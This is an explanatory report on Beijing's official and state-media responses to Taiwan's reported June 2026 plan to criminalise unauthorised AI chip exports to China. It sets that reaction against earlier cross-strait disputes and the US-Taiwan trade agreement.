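# Beijing's reaction to Taiwan's proposed ban on AI chip exports to China, June 2026

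## What Taiwan was reported to be planning, and who speaks for Beijing

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Taiwan was considering restricting sales of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to all customers in mainland China, which would let Taiwanese prosecutors treat unauthorised exports as crimes for the first time. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded on 10 June with an article in which an analyst accused Taipei of currying favour with Washington. On 17 June the Taiwan Affairs Office, which speaks for Beijing on Taiwan and is part of China's State Council (its cabinet), said at a press briefing that the restrictions would violate market principles and damage Taiwan's own chip industry.

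Much of the world's AI hardware comes from Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors that the US company Nvidia designs, and other Taiwanese firms build them into AI servers, the data-centre computers that train and run AI models. Foxconn has about 40% of the world market for AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*. Washington has tried since 2022 to keep the most powerful of this hardware out of China. Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, which Taiwan's elected government rejects.

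### From named companies to a whole market

Anonymous sources familiar with the plan told Bloomberg it was part of trade talks between Taiwan and the United States. Bloomberg's report, which the Taipei Times ran as *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), described the controls as among the most far-reaching steps President Lai Ching-te's administration had taken to protect Taiwan's technology and security.

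Until then Taiwan had restricted chip sales to China mainly according to who the buyer was. Taiwanese firms need permission to sell controlled goods to companies and bodies on the economics ministry's entity list. The ministry added Huawei, the Chinese technology group, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in June 2025. But smugglers can avoid the list by selling to the many Chinese buyers that are not on it. Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), raised this problem in the legislature on 17 June, asking whether Huawei or SMIC had been the Chinese buyer in a recent case of diverted Nvidia chips. The ministry said neither had, according to the broadcaster SET (三立新聞網) in *鍾佳濱痛斥台灣晶片出口中國未管制 龔明鑫說明！* (2026).

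Under the reported plan, Taiwan would look at whether the customer was in China and how powerful the chip was, and the buyer's name would matter much less. One of Bloomberg's sources expected a cutoff at a certain level of processing power, as in the American rules.

Washington measures chips by Total Processing Performance, which combines how much calculation a chip can do with the precision of each operation. According to Tom's Hardware, since January 2026 the US had considered licences for China case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and whose memory moved less than 6,500 gigabytes of data per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are roughly in that class. Anything above those limits stayed barred. Because that policy was only five months old in June, a Taiwanese rule with a fixed threshold would have raised the awkward question of whether Taipei meant to follow every later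 American change as well.

A Taiwanese threshold would catch people in Taiwan who buy finished servers and send them on to China, which US rules do not stop. The plan was aimed less at TSMC than the headlines might suggest, since US rules already keep it from making advanced chips for Chinese customers. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Inventec, Gigabyte and Asustek would have the most new checking to do.

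One source told Bloomberg that Taiwan had agreed to "directionally follow the US approach" but had not entirely decided how far to adopt American policies. Details still had to be settled before senior officials on both sides could review the arrangement and sign off on it. Bloomberg's report gave no figure for the threshold and no date.

It also mentioned customers in China but not Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Washington was debating how to treat those subsidiaries the same week, and Taipei was deciding how closely to copy US rules that were still being rewritten. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau had just said that sales to such subsidiaries in third countries, such as Malaysia, need a licence. Two senators, one from each party, then asked for tighter rules on contract manufacturers such as TSMC, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government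 to close chip loophole* (2026).

In June, Beijing was therefore responding to a plan that no senior official had approved and that the public knew about through anonymous sources. Chen Binhua, spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office, allowed for this by beginning the answer "If the reports were true", in the English wording of Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026).

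### Why smuggling chips to China was not a crime in Taiwan

The plan's legal purpose was to close a gap between American and Taiwanese law. The gap would matter, for example, if a Chinese company not on Taiwan's entity list wanted to buy a server full of restricted Nvidia chips that was already in Taiwan.

Since 2022, US law has forbidden the sale without a licence from Washington. The US imposed the controls to keep China's military from gaining an edge through advanced Nvidia processors. They apply even though the server is in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, which advanced AI chips depend on. A Taiwanese court, however, cannot try someone solely for breaching US regulations. Taiwanese officials could warn the seller that the deal might break US rules, but to prosecute a seller who went ahead, they had to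 find a Taiwanese law that the seller had also broken.

The natural candidate is Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act. It requires firms to get a permit to export what Taiwan calls strategic high-tech commodities, and it treats a breach more severely when the goods go to a place that Taiwan has designated as a restricted area for them. China is a restricted area only for 12 types of equipment for making semiconductor wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and not for chips themselves. 許 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster, in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, that this was still so in November 2026, when the legislature held a hearing on the law.

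So the seller of the server risks a fine, but not prison, for exporting it without a permit. Bloomberg is right that Taiwan did not consider such exports a crime, though Taiwan did control them.

According to Chung, the law came to restrict the machines but not the chips because Taiwan did not want China to master wafer-making. Taiwan had little reason to restrict the chips, because Taiwanese companies at the time sent them to factories in China to be assembled into products for the American market. That reasoning does not apply to AI servers, which Chinese buyers want to keep and run.

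The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, defended the existing system on different grounds. Kung told the legislature that Taiwan based its controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 states on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, and that Taiwan cooperated when the US had sanctioned a particular company. This fairly describes how Taiwan's list came about, but it does not answer Chung's objection, because the US set its own limits on AI chips for China, and they go beyond what the Wassenaar members have agreed.

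A case in May 2026 had shown the practical effect of this gap. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung detained three people for allegedly falsifying documents in connection with roughly 50 servers containing Nvidia chips. They were the first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers in Taiwan. *台灣對銷往中國AI晶片出口祭出新管制？* (林, 2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper the Liberty Times, described falsifying documents as a comparatively minor offence. According to Bloomberg, it can also be harder to prove, which limits the cases prosecutors can bring, since they cannot charge forgery if a shipment's papers are in order. At the time of the June report, the authorities had not accused any company of wrongdoing.

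Taiwanese law protected the knowledge of how to make advanced chips far more strictly than it controlled where the finished chips went. In April, a month before the Keelung detentions, a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing proprietary data from TSMC.

Some of the pressure for change clearly came from Washington, and the extent of it bears on Beijing's whole complaint. The plan was part of trade talks with the US, and Lai had promised in 2025 to address American concerns about export controls. On 17 June Chung asked whether Taiwan had made arrests based on American intelligence, and the ministry said only that its cooperation with the US was ongoing.

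Taipei was under pressure at home as well as from Washington. On 26 June Chung appeared with the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese campaign group, to demand that the government add China to the restricted area for chips. According to 三立新聞網's *晶片走私供共軍造飛彈？* (2026), they blamed the trade authorities for failing to correct a mistake made under Ma Ying-jeou, whose presidency ended in 2016. They cited Chinese missiles as well as American wishes, though they too wanted Taiwan to use the US lists as a model.

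The government may not have needed a new statute. At the November hearing, Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the ministry already had the power to extend, by public notice, the list of goods restricted for China. Others wanted the legislature to write the chips into the law and raise the penalties.

### Taipei's first statements and the market's reaction

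Taiwan's economics ministry replied to Bloomberg on the evening of 9 June and did not deny the report. It said it would keep strengthening its management of strategic high-tech commodities, in line with international export control trends and for national security. A later version of Bloomberg's story, The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), gives the reply in English, including that Taiwan and the US were in talks on matters such as "the inclusion of advanced chips under regulatory control". The ministry also told the Liberty Times that the start date for the rules was still under discussion, which nearly confirms that there would be rules. It published the latest version of its entity list along with its reply, as TechNews 科技新報's *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) noted.

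Two days later, officials spoke more vaguely. On 11 June the deputy economics minister, Ho Chin-tsang, said that the US had tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in recent years, and that Taiwan would keep consulting Washington about illegal transshipment, which means sending goods through a third place on the way to their real destination. The Cabinet's spokesperson, Lee Hui-chih, called the US Taiwan's most important trading partner and said the two sides shared export-control goals. In the remarks that ETtoday新聞雲's *加嚴管制AI晶片出口中國？* (2026) quotes, neither official mentioned a ban or named China. Their vagueness is understandable, since the government was still negotiating and could expect a rebuke from Beijing.

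On 17 June, the same day Chen told reporters in Beijing what the plan would mean if the reports were true, Kung said in Taipei that the economics ministry had begun work on amending the law. The ministry would move quickly but first had to reach agreement with the national security agencies, the finance ministry and the National Science and Technology Council, according to *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社).

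TechNews 科技新報's *台灣研議管制銷往中國 AI 晶片出口* (2026) reported that TSMC's US-listed shares fell by as much as 4.96% after Bloomberg published its story, then recovered to close 0.26% higher. In early trading in Taipei on 10 June, Gigabyte fell by up to 3.2% and Asustek by up to 4.4%, more than the market as a whole.

A day's share prices are weak evidence of the long-run cost of a rule whose terms nobody yet knew, but the pattern fits how the plan would work. TSMC already could not make advanced chips for Chinese customers, while companies that assemble and sell Nvidia-powered servers would have to watch more closely where their products ended up.

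### Who speaks for Beijing

Chinese statements about Taiwan come from several offices and a large state press, and some commit the government more than others.

Of the bodies that speak for Beijing, the Commerce Ministry is the one that can change what companies may do. It administers China's export controls, and when it puts a foreign or Taiwanese company on its control list, Chinese exporters must stop selling dual-use items to that company. It listed eight Taiwanese entities in July 2025. These notices are legal acts, so they are the first thing to check for signs that Beijing has retaliated over chips.

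The Taiwan Affairs Office carries political weight instead. It is also the Taiwan Work Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee, so its spokespeople speak for both party and state, mainly by answering journalists' questions at regular press briefings. Chen gave the June 2026 reply. Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026) reports that a colleague, Zhu Fenglian, gave another in much the same vocabulary on 4 November. Such replies are an authoritative guide to how Beijing wants others to see an event, but they need not announce any action, and Chen's announced none.

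The Foreign Ministry's role is less settled. Because Beijing considers Taiwan a domestic matter, the ministry's spokespeople often refer questions about the island to the Taiwan Affairs Office. They comment more readily when another country is involved, as in a dispute over American export controls. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC in 2025. The ministry usually intends its statements partly for Washington.

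State media need more care because they carry both official statements and commentary. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes English reports of spokespeople's briefings that are convenient but selective. China News Service, another state agency, published a fuller Chinese account of the June briefing that includes the reporter's question as well as Chen's answer. The Henan news site Dahe (大河网) reprinted it as *台当局拟严管AI芯片输入大陆 国台办回应* (2026).

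The Global Times belongs to the group that publishes the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but its commentary is not in itself a government statement. The Global Times article *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) attributes its harshest predictions to unnamed observers and to Li Yong, an executive council member of the China Society for WTO Studies, for whom the article mentions no government post. It also describes past measures and statements by the Commerce and Foreign Ministries, so a hurried reader could easily mistake Li's forecast for theirs. Such an article is decent evidence of which arguments a party-run newspaper considers acceptable, but poor evidence of what the government will do.

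All these sources say "DPP authorities" rather than "government", because Beijing does not accept that Taiwan has a government of its own. The term also lets them blame Lai's party while presenting the island's people and companies as its victims. This allowed Chen to denounce the DPP and invite Taiwanese businesses to invest on the mainland in the same answer.

"Taiwan region" implies that Taiwan is Chinese territory. The Global Times writes of "Taiwan regional authorities", as one might of a provincial administration, and of Taiwan's "so-called export control list", as if a region could not properly have one. "Chinese mainland" also implies that Taiwan is the other part of one country. These terms portray a Taiwanese export control as a local party obstructing commerce within China on behalf of a foreign power, rather than as an ordinary trade measure by one government against another's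 companies.

The difference in terms between the two sides is less clear-cut than Beijing's usage suggests. Taiwanese news reports mostly use "China", but Taiwan's statutes use "the mainland area", which dates from when Taipei also claimed to govern the whole country. Lin used that term at the November hearing when proposing a special list of high-tech goods for China.

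## Beijing's responses to earlier chip disputes, June 2025 to May 2026

By June 2026 Chinese officials had been criticising Taiwan's chip policy for a year and already had most of the phrases they would use against the proposed ban. In July 2025 China put Taiwanese organisations on its export-control list for the first time. This would be the main precedent for punishing Taiwan over the 2026 plan if Beijing meant it as retaliation for Taiwan's own chip controls, but the evidence for that motive is mixed.

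### Huawei and SMIC join Taiwan's entity list

Taiwan's trade agency updated its entity list on 10 June 2025 and announced the change on 15 June. The update added 601 names from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and mainland China, bringing the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Much of the update looks routine, since the agency said it had mainly followed the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. It gave arms proliferation and national security as its reasons. Firms could still apply for a permit to sell to listed entities, so the listing was not an outright ban, as MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) explains.

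Including the two big Chinese companies was not routine. Washington had told Taipei for years that Huawei was helping China's military, but Lai's administration did not reach that conclusion itself until June 2025, according to a later Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. Nusca (2025), in *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech*, cited reports from two years earlier that several Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip plants in mainland China.

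The Foreign Ministry responded first, on 17 June, two days after the announcement. A Bloomberg reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about Taiwan's decision and described it as a response to US pressure, which made it easy for Guo to treat the listing as an American act. His answer, recorded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), was two sentences long. In the first, he accused the United States of politicising trade, abusing export controls and practising "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying American law abroad. He mentioned Taiwan only in the second, saying that the DPP authorities' "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the U.S." would harm Taiwan's interests. He did not threaten any action.

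On 25 June 2025, Taiwan Affairs Office spokesperson Zhu Fenglian called Taiwan's technology blacklist "despicable" and accused Taipei of "sinister and evil tactics", as quoted in AFP's *China calls Taiwan's tech blacklist 'despicable'* (2025). Zhu said the DPP wanted to help Washington suppress mainland companies in return for foreign support for independence. Zhu also said Beijing would take measures to maintain "the normal order" of cross-strait trade and to protect people on both sides.

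The English versions differ on how strong those measures were to be. AFP uses "effective", while Global Times' *Mainland slams DPP for 'selling out' Taiwan amid US tariffs* (2025) uses "forceful", so the adjective is weak evidence of what Beijing planned. Zhu named no measure, target or date. Maintaining the "normal order" of trade could also involve anything from sanctions to new incentives for Taiwanese investors.

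Zhu also said that technological blockades could not stop innovation on the mainland or delay its industrial upgrading. According to MLex's *China criticizes Taiwan for adding Huawei, SMIC to strategic export-control list* (2025), Zhu said the DPP's actions would damage Taiwanese companies' competitiveness and hold back the island's economy. Both claims can be true if mainland buyers can find other suppliers, because Taiwanese sellers would then bear most of the loss. The Global Times cited an industry analyst who said that more than 30 Taiwanese firms had supplied Huawei in recent years, in deals worth tens of billions of New Taiwan dollars, or at least several hundred million US dollars.

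At the same briefing, Zhu answered a question about American tariffs. In April the United States had announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, then cut it to 10% for 90 days while the two sides negotiated. Nearly 70 Taiwanese labour unions had formed an alliance and were demanding to join the talks. Zhu accused the DPP of servility towards Washington and of betraying Taiwan's strongest industries. From then on, Beijing's complaints about chip controls were hard to distinguish from its complaints about trade concessions.

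### The ban on exports to eight Taiwanese entities

On 9 July 2025, two weeks after Zhu's promise, China's Commerce Ministry added eight Taiwanese companies and institutes to its export control list, banning exports of dual-use items to them. Exporters had to stop shipments already under way but could apply to the ministry for permission in special circumstances. The list had previously held 71 entries, for American companies and other bodies, according to CISTEC's *中国が輸出管理規制ユーザーリストに台湾企業等を掲載* (2025), an analysis by a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls.

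The eight entities work in aerospace and shipbuilding, and several are central to Taiwan's arms industry. Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation (AIDC) builds military aircraft, and its largest shareholder is Taiwan's economics ministry. The National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology develops missiles. CSBC, Jong Shyn and Lungteh build naval vessels. The others are Geosat Aerospace & Technology, JC Tech and GWS Technologies. Beijing did not list TSMC, Foxconn or any other major chip or server company.

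China's decision to put eight Taiwanese firms on its export control list seems to have had little direct effect. AIDC said its defence business bought nothing from Chinese suppliers and that it expected limited effects on its civilian work. CSBC called the Chinese share of its supply chain "extremely small", and Lungteh said it could easily replace the Chinese parts in its commercial projects. These statements, collected in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan unfazed as China puts 8 Taiwanese firms on export control list* (2025), come from companies with good reason to reassure their customers, but they are plausible because a defence industry preparing for a Chinese attack would not want to depend on Chinese parts.

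The ban could also cover foreign companies, because Chinese regulations let the ministry apply its controls to those that pass on Chinese dual-use goods or use them to make products abroad. The ministry did not say in its notice whether it was using that power. CISTEC thought the ban probably covered re-exports to the eight and told Japanese companies to take great care. If CISTEC was right, Beijing was claiming much the same power over foreign companies that Guo had condemned Washington for claiming three weeks earlier.

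No official that day called the ban a reply to the listing of Huawei and SMIC. The notice cited national security and non-proliferation. The ministry's spokesperson said the eight had deliberately cooperated with separatists who sought "independence" by force. Chen Binhua of the Taiwan Affairs Office called the ban a stern warning to those separatists and promised to punish companies that assisted them. Neither spokesperson mentioned chips or Taiwan's entity list.

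A week later Chen came closer to linking the ban to the chip listing. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles the government's China policy, had accused Beijing of weaponising trade. Chen responded with rhetorical questions, including one about who was obeying the United States and "engaging in decoupling". Chen then called the ban a just action to maintain the normal order of cross-strait trade and the well-being of people on both sides, according to Global Times' *Placing 8 Taiwan entities on export control list is mainland's necessary move* (2025). Zhu had promised to protect almost exactly the same things on 25 June, when asked about Huawei and SMIC. The similar wording suggests that Beijing was happy for listeners to connect the ban with the listing. Still, Chinese spokespeople often repeat such formulas, and Chen did not name the chip listing either.

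The explicit link between Beijing's ban and Taiwan's controls on Huawei and SMIC came from commentators. Chang Wu-ueh, who directs a centre for cross-strait relations at Tamkang University in Taiwan, listed the controls first among several likely causes. Chang also pointed to Taiwan's annual Han Kuang military exercise, which began the day Beijing announced the ban. Huanqiu, the Global Times' Chinese-language website, repeated Chang's explanation, attributing it to a Taiwanese scholar. Wu Se-chih, a consultant at the research group Taiwan Thinktank, gave more weight to Lai's recent speeches and the DPP's efforts to make Taiwan's defence more self-reliant. Wu called the ban "more superficial than substantive".

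The choice of targets fits the official reason better than the theory that Beijing was retaliating for chip controls. Such retaliation would more naturally have targeted chip companies, or materials they need, than shipyards that bought little from China. The timing and Chen's wording make it reasonable to think that the listing contributed, but the ban is not a clear precedent for retaliation over chips, and anyone who cites it as one should mention that Beijing gave another reason.

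### The curb on chips for South Africa

On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send most kinds of chips to South Africa. South Africa wanted to downgrade Taiwan's representative office, which serves as an embassy, and move it from Pretoria to Johannesburg. According to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025), Taiwan had never before used its chip industry as a weapon against a country close to China. O'Kane (2025) reported in *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls* that the restrictions covered 47 semiconductor products, including ordinary parts such as diodes.

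Guo responded for the Foreign Ministry the next day, accusing Taiwan of "weaponizing chips" to resist the international consensus that there is one China, and of destabilising global supply chains. In July, Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council had accused Beijing of using trade as a weapon.

Guo also argued that the measure would fail commercially because South Africa could buy chips elsewhere. Guo said China had about 28% of the world's capacity for mature chips, the older and simpler kinds used in cars and appliances. In 2024 the mainland exported three times as many chips to South Africa as Taiwan did, according to South African customs figures that Guo cited in CGTN's *Spokesperson* (2025). Guo also offered closer cooperation on chips. The commercial argument is reasonable for diodes but would not carry over to advanced AI processors, which have far fewer suppliers.

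Taiwan suspended its South African restrictions on 25 September. Its economics ministry said that after talking to the foreign ministry it had "decided to suspend the release of this announcement". The foreign ministry connected the decision to a South African request for negotiations, according to BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025). The suspension came a day after Guo's criticism, but Guo had made no threats, and the South African request is enough to explain the timing.

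Accounts differ on whether the curb ever applied. Bloomberg wrote that Taiwan "now requires" approval, but Crest Africa's *Taiwan Halts Planned Semiconductor Export Restrictions on South Africa* says that the rules were to start in late November, after 60 days' notice. If so, Taiwan withdrew them before they took effect. It was still considering such curbs in November, when its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said they were "among the options under assessment", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

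Guo did not accuse Taipei of servility in this dispute. Taiwan had acted on its own, over its diplomatic standing, and Washington had not asked for the curb. Beijing makes that accusation when it can point to an American demand, and by the end of 2025 Washington had made a large one.

### Trade talks and TSMC's American factories

The United States wanted Taiwanese companies, especially TSMC, to make more of their chips in America. TSMC was already building in Arizona and had announced a further $100 billion of US investment. The Taiwan Affairs Office treated each step as evidence that the DPP was giving away Taiwan's best industry.

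On 22 October 2025, a journalist asked Zhu about difficulties at TSMC's American factory. Zhu accused the DPP of "sacrificing" Taiwan's competitive industries for political gain and called for the two sides of the strait to cooperate on AI, according to China Daily's *Mainland spokesperson calls for cross-Strait joint efforts to resist external challenges* (2025).

Chen went further on 10 December, when asked about a reported American demand for more than $300 billion of investment and help in training American chip workers. Chen said that Lai's administration had "knelt before even negotiating" and was voluntarily giving up TSMC. Chen also said that an investment on that scale would have a huge impact on Taiwan's economy and weaken its autonomy, but offered no figures for jobs or output lost. According to the translation by Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University in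 the United States, Chen said TSMC "was forced to announce" its extra $100 billion.

Two weeks later another spokesperson, Peng Qing'en, put the complaint in more economic terms. Taiwan had sent representatives to an American summit on technology supply chains, hoping to play a part in a "democratic" semiconductor supply chain. Peng said that this violated "economic and market principles" and would destroy Taiwan's "economic lifeline", according to Taiwan Security Monitor. The Taiwan Affairs Office made the same appeal to the market about AI chips six months later.

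The negotiations continued after both speeches, and on 15 January 2026 Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on investment. Taiwanese chip and technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would offer another $250 billion in credit guarantees to companies investing there. The United States would cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

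The investment figure was lower than the one Chen had attacked. Adding the two sums to get $500 billion would be misleading, because a guarantee mostly backs borrowing and costs the guarantor money only if a borrower fails to repay. Thompson Hine (2026), a US law firm, noted that the governments did not release the full text at first, so the public had only an American fact sheet.

The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade followed on 12 February. Its parties are the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which serve as embassies in practice because Washington has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. The 15% tariff includes the normal US duty on a product, so the United States adds only enough to bring the total to 15%, and nothing if the normal duty is already 15% or more.

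In return, Taiwan agreed to eliminate or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers to American goods and to help its companies buy nearly $85 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment from 2025 to 2029. The largest part, $44.4 billion, is for liquefied natural gas and crude oil. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says that under the January memorandum, Taiwan's chips would get preferential treatment in any new US tariffs on semiconductors. Washington would take Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment" into account, so Taiwan's chipmakers had a financial interest in what their government did about export controls.

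### What Taiwan promised about export controls

The commitments most relevant to the June 2026 plan are in Article 5.2 of American Institute in Taiwan and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Under it, Taiwan must:

- keep an effective export-control system, align it with the US controls in force, and ensure that nobody undermines those controls or supplies what they hold back;
- issue additional rules to prevent the diversion of advanced semiconductors, advanced computing items, machine tools and other critical technologies to "covered nations", a term in US law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
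- align its rules with those of the United States, particularly the foreign direct product rule on semiconductors;
- set up effective means of taking both administrative and criminal action against smuggling and breaches of export controls;
- begin the legal reforms needed for "catch-all" controls, which let officials stop a sale on national security grounds even if the goods are on no control list, and for controls on intangible technology;
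- consult Washington regularly with a view to restricting Taiwanese dealings with anyone on the US Entity List or the US Treasury's sanctions lists.

The plan that Bloomberg reported in June appears to be Taipei's first step towards carrying out the commitments on this list, which already included stricter rules on advanced chips for China and criminal penalties for smugglers. This article of the agreement sets no performance threshold for chips and no deadlines, and both were still undecided in June. Other parts of the agreement, such as those on labour law, do have deadlines.

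Taiwan could also lose favourable treatment by moving slowly. Under Article 5.4, the United States will consider how well Taiwan has carried out the security provisions when it decides on tariff exceptions and other favours. The same article lets Washington end the agreement and restore its earlier tariff if Taiwan signs a new free trade or preferential economic agreement with a covered nation. The economic integration that the Taiwan Affairs Office keeps recommending to Taiwanese businesses could therefore bring back that tariff.

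In February the agreement was signed but not yet binding. It can take effect only after each side notifies the other that it has completed its internal procedures. Taiwan's procedures include review by the legislature, where the DPP has no majority. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026) predicted that approval there would be the hardest step.

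The text partly supports Beijing's complaint. Every obligation in Article 5.2 falls on Taiwan, and several require it to follow American rules that Washington can change on its own. But "currying favour" poorly describes the whole bargain, because Taipei accepted these obligations in exchange for lower tariffs and protection from new ones on its most valuable export. The phrase also leaves out Taiwan's own reasons for keeping advanced chips from a military that threatens it.

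Beijing's spokespeople maintained their position in the spring. On 1 April 2026, Zhang Han of the Taiwan Affairs Office said that Lai's "non-red supply chain", meaning one without China, amounted to handing Taiwan's industries to others. Zhang then invited Taiwanese businesses to share in the mainland's new five-year plan, according to Taiwan Security Monitor.

Taipei was wary of publicizing its enforcement. When prosecutors detained the three suspected server smugglers in May, their press release did not mention that the alleged route ran through Japan, or that they suspected the three of having already sent at least one batch there and on to Hong Kong. Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times presents these omissions, like the retreat over South Africa, as a sign of how uneasy Taiwan's leaders were about restricting chip exports.

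### How quickly Beijing spoke, and what followed

| Dispute | Who spoke, and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Listing of Huawei and SMIC, announced 15 June 2025 | Foreign Ministry after 2 days; Taiwan Affairs Office after 10 | Commerce Ministry's dual-use ban on eight entities after 24 days, officially for another reason |
| Curb on chips for South Africa, announced 23 September 2025 | Foreign Ministry after 1 day | None in the Foreign Ministry's statement; Taiwan suspended the curb after 2 days |
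| TSMC's American investment and the US trade talks, October 2025 to April 2026 | Taiwan Affairs Office, at regular briefings before and after the two sides signed | None in the statements |

The Taiwan Affairs Office's slower replies were probably due to its briefing schedule. It gave all its answers on TSMC and supply chains, and its answer on Huawei and SMIC, on Wednesdays, so journalists often had to wait for the next briefing. The eight days between Bloomberg's June 2026 report and Chen's reply, also on a Wednesday, are therefore no sign that Beijing was hesitating or preparing a larger response.

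## The Global Times article of 10 June 2026

The Global Times published an English article on the plan at 6:08 pm on Wednesday 10 June, the day after Bloomberg's story and a week before the Taiwan Affairs Office commented. Some later references date the article to 11 June. It was credited to "GT staff reporters", who mostly summarised Bloomberg's story and added hostile comment. The only interviewee they named was Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies.

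### Who made each claim

After outlining the plan, the Global Times cited an unnamed "Chinese mainland expert", who called the restrictions a classic example of the DPP willingly serving as a pawn of the United States. The expert said that by using the chip industry as a "certificate of loyalty", the DPP risked turning Taiwan from a "high-tech island" into a "hollowed-out island".

In the classical Chinese novel *Water Margin*, bandits demand a "certificate of loyalty" (*touming zhuang*) from a recruit, who must kill someone to show that he cannot turn back. By using the phrase, the expert was accusing Taipei of harming its own people to win a patron's trust.

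Near the end of the article, Li says that Taipei is disregarding Taiwanese companies and residents to curry favour with Washington. Li also says that "facts have proven" that no export ban will hold back high technology on the mainland, and that this ban would have "catastrophic consequences" for Taiwan's chip industry and gradually hollow out its core competitiveness. The article includes no figures or examples from Li to support these last two claims. Although Li's society studies the World Trade Organization, Li is not quoted as arguing that a ban would break its rules.

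Li and the unnamed expert may well be the same person. The headline mentions a single analyst, and Li and the expert both accuse Taipei of currying favour and predict hollowing out. Reporters also often summarise a source's views at the top of a story and give the name further down.

The article last cites "Chinese mainland observers", also unnamed, who said that Washington ultimately wants to drain Taiwan of its whole chip industry, so "kneeling to the US" would only destroy the island's high technology. They compared the plan with January's investment memorandum, which they called an unequal deal that sold out Taiwan's core industries. "Unequal" recalls the treaties that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century.

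The comparison treats two different kinds of damage as one. The memorandum encourages Taiwanese companies to build factories in the United States, which could reduce the share of chips made in Taiwan. Under an export ban, companies would lose some sales in China, but the ban would not move their factories. The two could be linked, because companies that lost Chinese sales would depend more on American customers, who might then press them harder to produce in the United States. Nobody the reporters quoted made that argument.

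Much of the vocabulary came from earlier official statements, including complaints about factories leaving Taiwan, which the experts applied to a plan to restrict server exports to China. In June 2025, Guo Jiakun had accused the DPP of kneeling. The page also links to three earlier Global Times stories in which the Taiwan Affairs Office made similar complaints about TSMC. In January 2026, the office objected to new plants in Arizona, which according to the headline would hollow out Taiwan's chip advantages. In February, it objected to TSMC's plan to make 3-nanometre chips, among the most advanced, in Japan, and again accused the DPP of using the company to curry favour.

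### The criticism from Taiwan

Before quoting Li, the Global Times wrote that the plan had drawn "harsh criticism" from some Taiwanese media, and it quoted two outlets. This was useful because readers who would discount a mainland expert might trust a Taipei newspaper.

The first, the United Daily News, leans towards the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, which favours closer ties with the mainland. It had quoted industry insiders as saying that a ban "is bound to increase corporate compliance costs". The second, the financial news site cnyes.com, noted that Taiwan has TSMC and many companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, and said that further restrictions on the mainland market "could impact the business of these related companies".

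Neither quotation is harsh. A supporter of the plan could accept the first, since any new export rule means more checking, and the second describes only a possible effect. Neither outlet is quoted accusing Taipei of serving Washington. The Global Times links to its own earlier stories but gives no headline, author or link for either report, so readers cannot easily check the context. If either outlet had written anything stronger, though, the Global Times would have had good reason to quote it.

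The cnyes passage, which the Global Times quoted as Taiwanese criticism, may be a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg had written that new restrictions "may impact industry officials in Taiwan", and mentioned both the island's dominance in making AI chips and the companies that assemble Nvidia processors into servers for data centres. The cnyes passage contains the same points.

The reporters added, citing unspecified media reports, that mainland clients accounted for 7% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter. This is the article's only figure on what a ban might cost, and it is a poor measure of that. TSMC already cannot make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, as the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce noted that day, so most of the 7% must come from other chips, which the plan would probably not affect. The reporters gave no figure for the server makers, which had more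 at stake.

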